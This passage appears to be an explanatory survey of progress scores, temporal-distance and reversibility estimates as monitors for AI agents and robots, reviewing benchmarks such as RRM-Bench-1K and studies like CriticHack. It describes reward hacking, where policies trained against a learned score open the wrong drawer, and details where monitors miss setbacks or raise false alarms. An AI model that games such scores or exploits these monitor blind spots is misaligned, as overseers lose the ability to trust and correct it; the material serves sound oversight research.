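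Knowing how difficult the tasks are helps the policy choose which to attempt. With 2 million tokens, one of the agents solved 162 tasks when the policy used difficulty and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. So a tool with a pooled AUROC of 0.9 may well be valuable, but for deciding what to attempt rather than when to intervene.

These thresholds don't apply to an overseer who wants to prevent damage. Many false alarms are acceptable if an alarm leads to a two-minute check instead of ending the run, and a missed failure could destroy the only copy of an experiment. But with a within-task AUROC of 0.55, checking the runs with the highest scores would catch only slightly more failures than checking the same number at random.

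### Asking about success or about progress

An overseer can also ask a model how the agent is doing, and the wording of the question matters. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two questions on recorded ALFWorld runs. The *value* question is whether the task will succeed after a given action, which amounts to estimating reachability. The *progress* question is whether the action helped to achieve the goal, which is closer to asking whether the distance fell.

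Six models served as judges. One of them, JEV, is a *decision model*, which answers with probabilities instead of text. When JEV could see the whole run, its answers to the value question barely differed between actions that completed a sub-goal and actions that changed nothing. The average gap within a run was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for the progress question. A judge that sees the whole run can usually tell how it ended, and the ending determines the right answer to the value question for every action in the run.

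A live overseer has only the part of the run that has happened so far. The table shows JEV's answers to the progress question for a task that required putting a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug away cold, then took it out and heated it.

| Action | Run up to the action | With the immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
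| Takes it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When JEV was not given the rest of the run, it rated the mistake as the most helpful action and most of the steps correcting it as unhelpful. Including the immediate result made the ratings less accurate, because the mug was now visibly in the cabinet. An overseer following these scores would have seen strong progress when the agent went wrong and then an apparent setback while it recovered.

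JEV makes the same mistake when it chooses the actions itself. When an agent was at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool, JEV gave a probability of 64% to putting the object down and 15% to the step that had to come first. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the goal, the probability of the necessary step rose to 78%. JEV could evidently identify that step, but it favored putting the object down because that was the easier part of the goal.

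Liu and colleagues also used JEV's scores as extra rewards in training a small agent on ALFWorld. When the scores were based on the whole run, the agent trained with the progress question succeeded at 82.9% of tasks, and the one trained with the value question at 69.3%. When the scores were based only on the run so far, the success rates were 78.3% and 79.0%. The advantage of asking about progress therefore depends on hindsight. Scores made with hindsight could still help a live monitor indirectly, as labels in its training data.

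Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, asked agents to estimate their progress as a percentage before each action on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. One agent put its progress at 80% because it treated a colour it had only seen on the page as already selected.

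The researchers then showed the agents example runs with percentages that the same model had assigned after learning the outcome. For the unselected colour, the estimate was now 45%. Success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random numbers instead of the assigned percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so not all of the gain came from them. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on shopping, and say they did not establish whether the estimates were accurate.

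They then trained smaller agents with a reward for progress, calculated from percentages that the agent itself assigned after each run. Over a run, this part of the reward adds up to an amount proportional to the last percentage minus the first. The agents did get better at shopping, with success rates on WebShop rising by up to 11.6 points. But training can also raise this part of the reward by making the agent's assessments more generous, so an overseer who wanted to rely on the percentages would have to check them against something else.

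## Do progress scores follow the task or elapsed time?

A separate model trained on recordings to score progress needs checking as much as an agent's own ratings do, because progress and elapsed time usually rise together in those recordings. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of frames in successful demonstrations as a common source of training labels. A typical label for step t of a demonstration with T steps is t/T.

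Suppose the task is to wipe a stain off a table. In a successful demonstration, the stain shrinks as the arm makes more strokes and time passes. A model could predict the progress labels from any of these changes, and we can't tell which one it has learned from successful demonstrations alone. We can tell whether it tracks the stain only when the stain stays despite the wiping, such as when a robot uses a dry rag.

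A score that follows the clock would keep the progress residual near zero however badly the robot was doing.

### A test that a timer passes

The usual test of a progress score is *value-order correlation*, or VOC, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. It is the rank correlation between the scores v₁, …, v_T of a video's frames and the order of the frames:

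VOC = correlation of [rank(v₁), …, rank(v_T)] with [1, …, T]

VOC is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before, and −1 if every frame scores lower. VOC is meant for expert videos, where progress should rise steadily. On any other video, it can penalise an accurate score. Suppose a robot drops a block during a successful run and picks it up again, so its true progress is 0, 20, 40, 10, 50 and 100%. A score that matches these values gets a VOC of 0.83, while a score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1.

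Ma and colleagues found the same confound in their method, GVL, which prompts a vision-language model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model's estimates tended to rise steadily whatever the video showed. GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to estimate progress from the content of each one. Only the first frame stays in place, because many videos would look just as plausible in reverse.

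### Robot runs with real setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark for cases where elapsed time doesn't match what the robot has achieved. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures weren't staged.

Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program converted the marks into a score over time. This reference score falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. In one run, the robot knocked over a shelf while putting books back on it, and the reference score dropped to zero. A score based on a count of completed actions would have ended at 0.25.

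Four *contrast suites* collect the cases that ordinary recordings rarely separate:

- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right movement without the right result, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot handles an object well, but it is the wrong object, the wrong destination or the wrong order.
- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves something, then either keeps it or loses it.
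- **Visibility:** one camera shows the decisive part of the scene and another hides some or all of it.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators (models that score a run): 19 specialised robot models, 7 general vision-language models, and JEV, the decision model from the ALFWorld tests. For most evaluators, they compared scores one second apart, using only intervals in which the reference rose or fell. The reference fell in 1,702 of these 17,381 intervals, or 9.8%.

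The table shows how well some of the evaluators detected these falls from a single camera. *Recall* is the share of real falls that the evaluator detected, *precision* is the share of its predicted falls that were real, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Evaluator | VOC | Recall | Precision | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 1.000 | 0% | none predicted | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 24% | 74% | 0.366 |
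| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | not applicable | 36% | 33% | 0.340 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 27% | 28% | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 47% | 17% | 0.252 |
| RynnValue, 4B | 0.459 | 51% | 15% | 0.235 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26% | 18% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 4% | 21% | 0.072 |

The timer has a higher VOC than any evaluator, but its score never falls, so it misses every setback. RoboReward is the evaluator most like the timer, with a VOC of 0.807 and an F1 of 0.072. It grades a run from 1 to 5, so many small changes don't affect the grade. For comparison, a score that fell in every interval would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 9.8% and an F1 of 0.178. Robometer's F1 is only slightly higher.

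RynnValue is the closest of these to a temporal distance, since it predicts the number of seconds until the task is complete. It detects about half of the falls, but 85% of the falls it predicts are false. Given its recall and precision, it predicts a fall in about 30% of the intervals in which the reference rose. An overseer who acted on every predicted fall would therefore get about 18 false alarms in a minute of steady progress. The test may understate RynnValue's abilities, because the model is given only eight frames from across the video and the scores between them are interpolated. However, the test leaves out intervals in which the reference stayed flat, so false alarms during a pause don't reduce the model's precision.

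The best F1, 0.366, comes from showing GPT-6.1 Sol the whole video before it scores any frame. Showing it two frames at a time is a more realistic test, because a live overseer doesn't have the rest of the video. This gives an F1 of 0.340, with more of the falls detected but many more false alarms.

The same comparison suggests that shuffling is no longer the best way to use a general model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 of 0.240 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.305 with the frames in order and 0.329 with two frames at a time. However, the prompts also differed in wording, and the one for ordered frames included a warning not to force the scores upwards.

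### Which setbacks the scores miss

About half of the falls in the benchmark's reference progress scores mark the end of a failed attempt, because these scores rise provisionally while the robot is trying and drop back if it fails. An evaluator that gives no credit until an attempt succeeds shows no fall at that point, and the test counts this as a miss. The low F1 scores therefore come partly from a scoring convention.

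Another 41% of the falls follow a drop or a failed release. The general models predict a fall in these cases much more often than they do overall. They do much worse on the 54 falls that follow a placement in the wrong spot, where no model's rate of predicted falls is more than four percentage points above its overall rate. Some specialised models do better, but none detects more than half of these falls. Unlike a dropped block, a block in the wrong basket looks like success unless the model checks the instruction. The probe on π0.5 had a similar weakness when the instruction named a different fruit.

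Only 66 drops in progress, all from seven runs, occur because the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these, even though it predicted a drop in only about 15% of intervals overall. VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward none. When the bookshelf fell, the scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted for that run dropped close to zero, but VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before.

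Scoring second by second is also a harsh test, since an overseer could average out brief errors, but averaging would not remove a consistent bias towards elapsed time. Liang and colleagues looked for this bias in 131 runs where the reference fell at some point or never reached completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the reference on most of these runs. This happened on 75% of the runs for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The bias is common but usually weak, since the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

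### Ranking finished runs

The same models are much more useful for judging finished runs. In 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, the run with GPT-6.1 Sol's highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time. The figure was 75% for Flora-Rewarder and JEV, and would have been 44% for a random choice. Final scores can also be used to filter training data. The 10% of runs that Robometer scored highest were all fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's top 10%, compared with 47% of randomly selected runs.

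RoboReward therefore filters runs very well even though it misses almost every setback. Filtering needs only the order of the final scores, so a model can misjudge every earlier moment and still choose the right runs. Filtering can also wait until the result is visible, whereas a monitor has to respond during the task, when a failing run may still look like a successful one. A monitor also makes many more judgements per run, each of which could be a false alarm.

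The model that detects setbacks best is not necessarily good at distinguishing failed runs from completed ones. VLAC-Cut has the highest F1 for detecting setbacks among the specialised single-camera models, but it gave half of the failed runs in the first two contrast suites a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task. Flora-Rewarder did this for 3% of the failed runs and Robometer for 9%.

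### Teaching a score to fall

Most proposed fixes add training examples in which time passes but progress doesn't rise. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates them by playing part of a successful video backwards. For example, it might show the first 60 frames of a 100-frame demonstration and then reverse through the last 20 of those, so that the label rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.40. In the reversed part, a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to let go of it.

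A test on 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks measured how well the resulting scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

A second experiment in *ReWiND* shows how easily a model can learn to track elapsed time. Normally, the model gets a position marker only for the first frame. When every frame had one, the rank correlation between scores and time in new demonstrations (VOC) rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the correlation for ordering attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The researchers think the model likely learned to raise its score whatever the video showed. Choosing between the two versions by VOC would therefore mean picking the one that is worse at judging attempts.

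Liang and colleagues point out that rewinding has a limit because real setbacks happen forwards in time. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas a reversed video of a grasp shows the gripper setting the cup down. Robometer also trains on rewound videos, but it registered only 26% of the falls in their benchmark.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses real mistakes instead. Human operators controlling a robot often fumble and try again, and annotators mark when the correction starts. Training then pushes the score at that moment below the scores shortly before and after it. The table shows how often each model ranked these moments correctly. The timer's results follow from the definitions.

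| Score | VOC | Before the mistake above retry | After recovery above retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| Trained with retry labels | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer's scores mostly follow elapsed time here. The comparison with RECAP-Value is fairer, because that model was trained to predict the time to success from the same recordings and started from the same pretrained network. Training on comparisons worked better (74.0%) than lowering the target score by a fixed amount around each retry (48.6%).

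Qin and colleagues then used the scores to give less weight to bad segments when training robots by imitation. The average success rate over four tasks was 80%, compared with 63% using RECAP-Value and 41% with equal weights. They tested the scores themselves on only 20 recordings per task. The method also learns only from mistakes that an operator noticed and tried to correct, and it assumes that the correction helped.

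In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate scores need both the history of a run and some planning over future outcomes. According to Liang and colleagues, the paper's training labels come from pieces of recordings with the frames kept in order, repeated or reversed. The repeated frames cover a case that rewinding leaves out, where time passes but the score should stay flat. They may not cover every stall, because a stuck robot often keeps moving.

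RRM-Bench-1K doesn't include the models from these three papers. The nearest evidence comes from VLAC-Cut, which was trained on runs with failures, setbacks and recoveries. It led the specialised single-camera models on F1, but the low recall for lost achievements suggests that training on setbacks in general is not enough. *RoboValue* (2026) tests recovery more directly by starting several runs from the same failure and letting only some recover.

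### When the camera doesn't show the answer

An evaluator should sometimes give no score. If a gripper hides the object it is holding, the image may look the same whether the task is going well or badly. In RRM-Bench-1K, switching to a camera that hid some of the evidence made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at telling rises in progress from falls.

In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of intervals when they judged two frames at a time. This is a poor test of whether they could recognise missing evidence, because the instructions allowed only two answers, "closer" and "further". When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible.

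More cameras help some models. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with the main camera to 0.514 with all three, using two moments at a time. The three-camera score is well above all the single-camera results.

*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests another remedy, a model that can reply that a question is unanswerable. The model compares an observation with a demonstration and estimates how far along the task is. On answerable questions, a trained version with 3 billion parameters had the best average results for the accuracy and order of its scores, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-5. Liang and colleagues note that the "unanswerable" reply means the observation doesn't match the demonstration, not that a view is missing. An overseer would need warnings of both problems, since a camera can point at the right objects without showing whether a drawer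 is open.

### Training against the score

Errors in a score become more serious when a policy is trained to raise it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase within the margin of error.

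The result also holds without Robometer's success estimate. Training with its developers' published recipe, which rewards estimated progress at each step, raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. The success rate went up, and Robometer had separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 before training. However, in most of those failures the robot achieved very little. When successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance.

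Luo and colleagues explain the growth of both outcomes with a standard model of training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In this model, training multiplies the probability of each run by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the run's score, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Under light training, the relative growth of an outcome c is proportional to

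E[r | c] − E[r],

its average score minus the average over all runs. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so both outcomes should grow at nearly the same rate and replace runs that achieve little. A score can therefore encourage a failure even if it ranks success higher.

The average scores come from the untrained policy, so the formula can be used to predict problems before training starts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one position, so they predicted a problem only in the arrangement that put a decoy of nearly the same colour there. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

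They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, the simulator moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and renders the images again. An upper drawer that the robot opened by mistake now looks closed, so opening it earns no credit. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The difference also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training and 10.8% after training with the re-rendered images, with 120 trials for each.

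A temporal distance can be a better training reward than visual similarity. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated agents by converting written instructions into goal states inside a learned model of the environment. When the reward was similarity to the goal state, an agent told to run could earn reward by standing still in a pose that looked right. Replacing similarity with a distance learned from recorded time gaps raised the average result over 19 tasks from 0.52 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. On seven of the tasks, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one rose from −0.02 to 0.54.

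Temporal distance did not always help. On a task with a kitchen burner, the agent scored 1.00 with similarity and 0.60 with temporal distance. When the researchers added temporal distance to GenRL, an earlier method that matches an agent's movements to a video step by step, its average score went from 0.60 to 0.59. They conclude that the distance helps only when combined with a suitable goal state.

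## What happens when an action cannot be undone?

If a robot drops a cup it is carrying to a table, it can usually pick the cup up again, so a good progress score should fall and then recover. If the cup breaks, the score should stay down, because the robot has reached a dead end, a state from which no action can bring that cup to the table in one piece.

The table compares a dead end with two other situations. In the *gamble*, the agent reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability one half and otherwise never gets there. On the *safe route*, it always arrives after 79 steps.

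| Measure | Gamble | Safe route | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible time | 10 | 79 | infinite |
| Expected time | infinite | 79 | infinite |
| Average time in runs that arrive | 10 | 79 | none |
| Value at −1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −54.8 | −54.8 | −100 |
| Successor distance in steps, γ = 0.99 | 79 | 79 | infinite |
| Successor distance in steps, γ = 0.999 | 703 | 79 | infinite |
| Chance of arriving within 50 steps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
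| Chance of ever arriving | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The expected time is infinite both at a dead end and in the gamble, where only some runs fail, so an infinite value can't distinguish the two. Averaging over only the runs that arrive ignores the failures and makes the gamble look far better than the safe route.

### Why trained networks give finite answers

An overseer will rarely see an infinite reading, because a trained network usually returns a finite number even at a dead end. One cause is the limited range of a value function. At γ = 0.99, a value that is 0.1 too high gives almost the same reading for a dead end (687 steps) as for a goal 1,000 steps away (683 steps).

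The number of recordings also limits how large a distance they can support. Suppose 300 recorded runs pass through a state and none reaches the goal. If the true chance of arriving were 1%, this would still happen about one time in twenty. A 1% chance converts to a successor distance of at least 458 steps at γ = 0.99, so the recordings can't rule out a distance as low as 458.

Most training datasets contain few visits to dead ends. Demonstrations usually show successes, and an operator who sees a robot get stuck may end the recording. The network then has to extrapolate from similar states, and a dead end can look much like a good state. For example, deleting the only copy of a dataset may remove just one folder from a disk and leave everything else the same.

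The true temporal distance from a dead end to the goal is infinite, but the network outputs a finite number. An overseer needs to know what numbers it gives at known dead ends, perhaps by creating dead ends in a test environment and recording the output. An estimated probability of reaching the goal is easier to interpret, because the correct value at a dead end is 0 and an estimate of 0.02 is close to it. But the network still needs examples of dead ends to get that close.

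### How the discount trades delay against risk

For a fixed policy, the successor distance of Myers and colleagues is −log E[γᴴ], where H is the hitting time and runs that never arrive count as zero. In the gamble, with γ = 0.99,

E[γᴴ] = ½ · 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.452.

The distance is therefore 0.794, which converts to 79 steps. More generally, if an agent arrives after n steps with probability p and otherwise never does,

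distance in steps = n + log(1/p) / log(1/γ).

The coin flip adds 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999, so the gamble's reading rises from 79 steps to 703 while the safe route's stays the same.

The discount factor γ determines how much risk of never reaching the goal counts the same as one step of delay. Discounting by γ = 0.99 per step has the same effect as a 1% chance, at every step, that the run ends permanently, so one step of delay counts as much as a 1% risk of never arriving. With γ = 0.999, it counts as much as a 0.1% risk.

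This can make a serious risk look small. At γ = 0.99, a 10% chance of permanent failure adds only 10.5 steps to the distance. An overseer could easily mistake that increase for a short pause or an error in the network.

The exchange rate can also change which route an agent chooses. If the alternative to the gamble is a safe route of 300 steps, an agent that minimises the distance will gamble at γ = 0.99 and take the safe route at γ = 0.999. Long tasks call for a high γ because distant goals are otherwise hard to measure, but raising γ also makes risk count for more, which may be unintended.

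The reachability curve, which gives the chance of arriving within each number of steps, shows delay and risk separately. In the gamble, it jumps to 50% at step 10 and stays there. On the safe route, it stays at zero until step 79 and then jumps to 100%. The position of the jump shows the delay, and the final height shows the chance of success. A curve that stops at 1,000 steps can't distinguish never arriving from arriving after step 1,000, but this doesn't matter if the run has a deadline of 1,000 steps.

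An overseer without a curve could estimate the number of steps n and the probability of success p from successor distances at two discount factors. Before conversion into steps, the gamble's distances are 0.794 at γ = 0.99 and 0.703 at γ = 0.999. Putting each distance into the formula gives two equations, whose solution is n = 10 and p = 0.5. This method is exact only if all successful runs take the same time.

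### Progress that cannot be undone

An action that can't be undone can still be the right one. Once an agent has sent a finished report, the distance back to the unsent draft is infinite, but the distance to the goal is zero. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of the data before writing the report, both distances are infinite. An overseer who raised an alarm whenever the agent couldn't return to an earlier state would interrupt it even when it had just reached its goal.

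Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for example because a target is next to a wall. Yet only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible.

The distance to the goal isn't enough on its own either. An agent that deletes someone's experiment to free disk space may move closer to its goal of a finished build. An overseer could also measure the distance to a state where the experiment's results exist, but only after thinking of that goal. An estimate of reversibility doesn't require anyone to list such goals in advance. It would flag both deleting the experiment and sending the report, which is acceptable if a person can quickly tell them apart.

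### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility* of an action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s afterwards. Computing this directly would mean searching for the best way back after every action. They use the order of events in recordings instead. The *precedence* of s over s′ is

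ψ(s, s′) = P(t < t′ | s occurs at time t and s′ at time t′),

where t and t′ are random visits to the two states in the same run. A network learns to estimate it by putting shuffled pairs of observations back in order. The *empirical reversibility* of an action is then an average over the states s′ that the action can lead to:

φ̄(s, a) = E[ψ(s′, s)].

Ferret illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball that fall from a table. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so dropping it has an empirical reversibility of 0. The ball bounces back up, so either position can come first and the value is about 0.5.

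Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least half the probability that the recorded policy returns to s. A value of 0.05 therefore means that this policy returns at most 10% of the time, though another policy might return more often.

In the corridor of eleven cells, for example, an agent that always steps right always visits cell 4 before cell 5. The step between them gets an empirical reversibility of 0, the same as breaking the glass, although a single step left would undo it. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn about this problem and assume their agents are still learning and act partly at random.

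Even random behaviour helps only when an action can be undone in a few steps. One push in Ferret's Sokoban example takes 17 actions to reverse. If an agent picks at random among four moves, the paper's bound can rule out a 17-move return only when φ̄ is below about 3 in 100 billion. The recordings an overseer has will often come from competent agents that follow a routine, so precedence could flag many harmless steps as irreversible.

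The method works well when the recordings suit it. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained it on random attempts to balance a pole on a cart, which lasted about 20 steps on average. They then used it to reject any proposed action whose estimated reversibility fell below a threshold and draw another. With the best threshold, even a random policy kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while two standard trained agents lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In a second test, an agent learned to cross a field without ever stepping on the grass, which would have turned permanently brown. In Sokoban, banning irreversible actions would make many levels impossible, so they penalized those actions instead, and the agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a set.

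### Asking for help and rolling back

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses labels from people instead of the order of events. Its method, PAINT, treats a state as reversible if it is still connected to the agent's starting states. An agent that gets stuck stays stuck until someone resets it, so a person only needs to find the first stuck state in each run. A binary search finds it with about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 steps.

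A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5. If the classifier is right, the agent is already stuck by then. To teach the agent to avoid these states, PAINT gives every action that leads to one the value (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest possible reward and ε is a small penalty. This value is lower than any return the agent could get by staying in reversible states.

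In simulation, the agents needed about 80 resets in a task of moving a mug and about 124 in a task of inserting a peg, or roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. Agents that used precedence to decide when to ask for a reset needed many more.

PAINT's classifier has weaknesses as a monitor. In a maze, it marked nearly everything off the path to the goal as stuck, including places the agent could easily leave. This helped the agent by keeping it on the path, but an overseer would get a false alarm whenever an agent took a harmless detour. If agents first get stuck late in training, the classifier may miss it and delay the call for help. PAINT also assumes that the best policy never leaves the reversible states, which rules out tasks that require an irreversible action, such as sending a report.

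Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility by counting. After each action, their program checks whether the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps, sets y to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and updates a running average:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + αy.

The agent receives a penalty for actions with a low Φ. The program also has a *rollback*, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. The table shows results for a small grid world with a cliff, where the agent loses 100 points for each fall.

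| Version | Falls per episode | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | −399.8 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 |

The paper's headline result, a 99.8% reduction in falls, comes entirely from the rollback. The reversibility penalty made ordinary Q-learning slightly worse in both the cliff environment and a second environment with a taxi. An agent that falls off the cliff goes back to the start and continues, so the cliff is not a dead end.

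The result is good evidence for keeping checkpoints, but not for this way of estimating reversibility. Sorstkins and colleagues note that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state. An overseer with a snapshot of the disk can use it to undo a deletion, but not to recall a sent email.

### Risk without delay

Dead-end discovery, a method from Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, estimates the outcome of a run instead of the way back. It uses two value functions with no discount (γ = 1):

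- For Q_D, the reward is −1 when a run ends badly and 0 otherwise. −Q_D(s, a) is then the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after action a.
- For Q_R, the reward is +1 when a run ends well and 0 otherwise. Q_R(s, a) is then the highest achievable probability of a good ending.

Delay doesn't affect either value. If failure in the gamble counts as a bad ending, Q_D is −0.5 and Q_R is 0.5, whether the goal is 10 steps away or 10,000. At a dead end, every action has a Q_D of −1 and a Q_R of 0.

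Q_D and Q_R are both useful because some failures have no clear ending. For example, a coding agent that has deleted a file it needs can keep running commands indefinitely. Unless reaching the time limit counts as a bad ending, Q_D could be 0, as if nothing were wrong. Q_R would also be 0, which would reveal the problem.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. Each step covered four hours and allowed 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On patients held out from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also flagged 2.7% of the dying patients as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so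 if all of them had records that early, the last two rates would mean about eight correct flags and five false ones.

Persistent flags were more informative. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed at the highest warning level for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, when treatments with better estimated outcomes were still available.

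These flags indicate high risk, and Fatemi and colleagues caution against reading them as certain dead ends. The threshold for Q_D was −0.25, far from the −1 of a true dead end, and nobody can check whether another treatment would have saved a patient. The researchers also did not test the method on data from another hospital.

### Checking an action before it happens

If an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment, a jump in its estimated distance from the goal afterwards comes too late to prevent the loss. The estimate just before the deletion may give no warning, because the agent could still have reached the goal in 40 steps by choosing a different command. The overseer therefore needs a distance estimate for each proposed action.

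Contrastive critics, Q_D and Q_R, and the precedence method can all evaluate an action before it is taken, because they take the action as an input. The overseer can compare the distance after the proposed command with the distance after the best alternative, and hold the command back if the difference is large. A progress score that uses only the images so far can't do this without a prediction of the action's effect.

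Coding agents are easier to check in one respect, because a command is available as text before it runs and can usually wait for a slow check. But the estimates are least reliable for actions that nobody has tried in a similar state. For this reason, Fatemi and colleagues rated patients' states by the median value over all treatments instead of the highest, which was more likely to be an extrapolation error.

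*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, looks for states from which failure is unavoidable. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative once a failure has happened, and computes

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the lowest margin that the agent will encounter even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does.

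This calculation normally requires exact equations of motion, which nobody has for a bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a *world model*, a network that predicts how actions will change its latents, as LeWorldModel does. A classifier trained on labelled images provides the margin.

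The first test of the method used a simulated car problem with a known exact solution. The learned V classified 97.6% of states correctly as safe or doomed, and misclassified a state as safe in only 0.3% of cases. When the training data contained no right turns, the method marked states as doomed if only a right turn could avoid a crash. A state can therefore be marked as doomed because the training data lacks the action that would save it.

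In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Even step 14 would be too late to save the blocks, so the filter checks each action before it is taken. The world model predicts the action's result, and if V is too low for that predicted result, a safety policy takes over. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Another filter, based on a discounted probability of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 cut failures from 28% to 22% but raised unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

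Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A badly trained policy spilled some in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The training data included 150 demonstrations of spills, because a world model can't predict a kind of failure that is missing from its data. The filter failed to prevent spills from two types of M&M bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags.

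Each new type of failure also normally requires training a new V. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter for many possible failures, so a user can use an image to specify what the robot should avoid while it is running.

### When the predicted outcome is wrong

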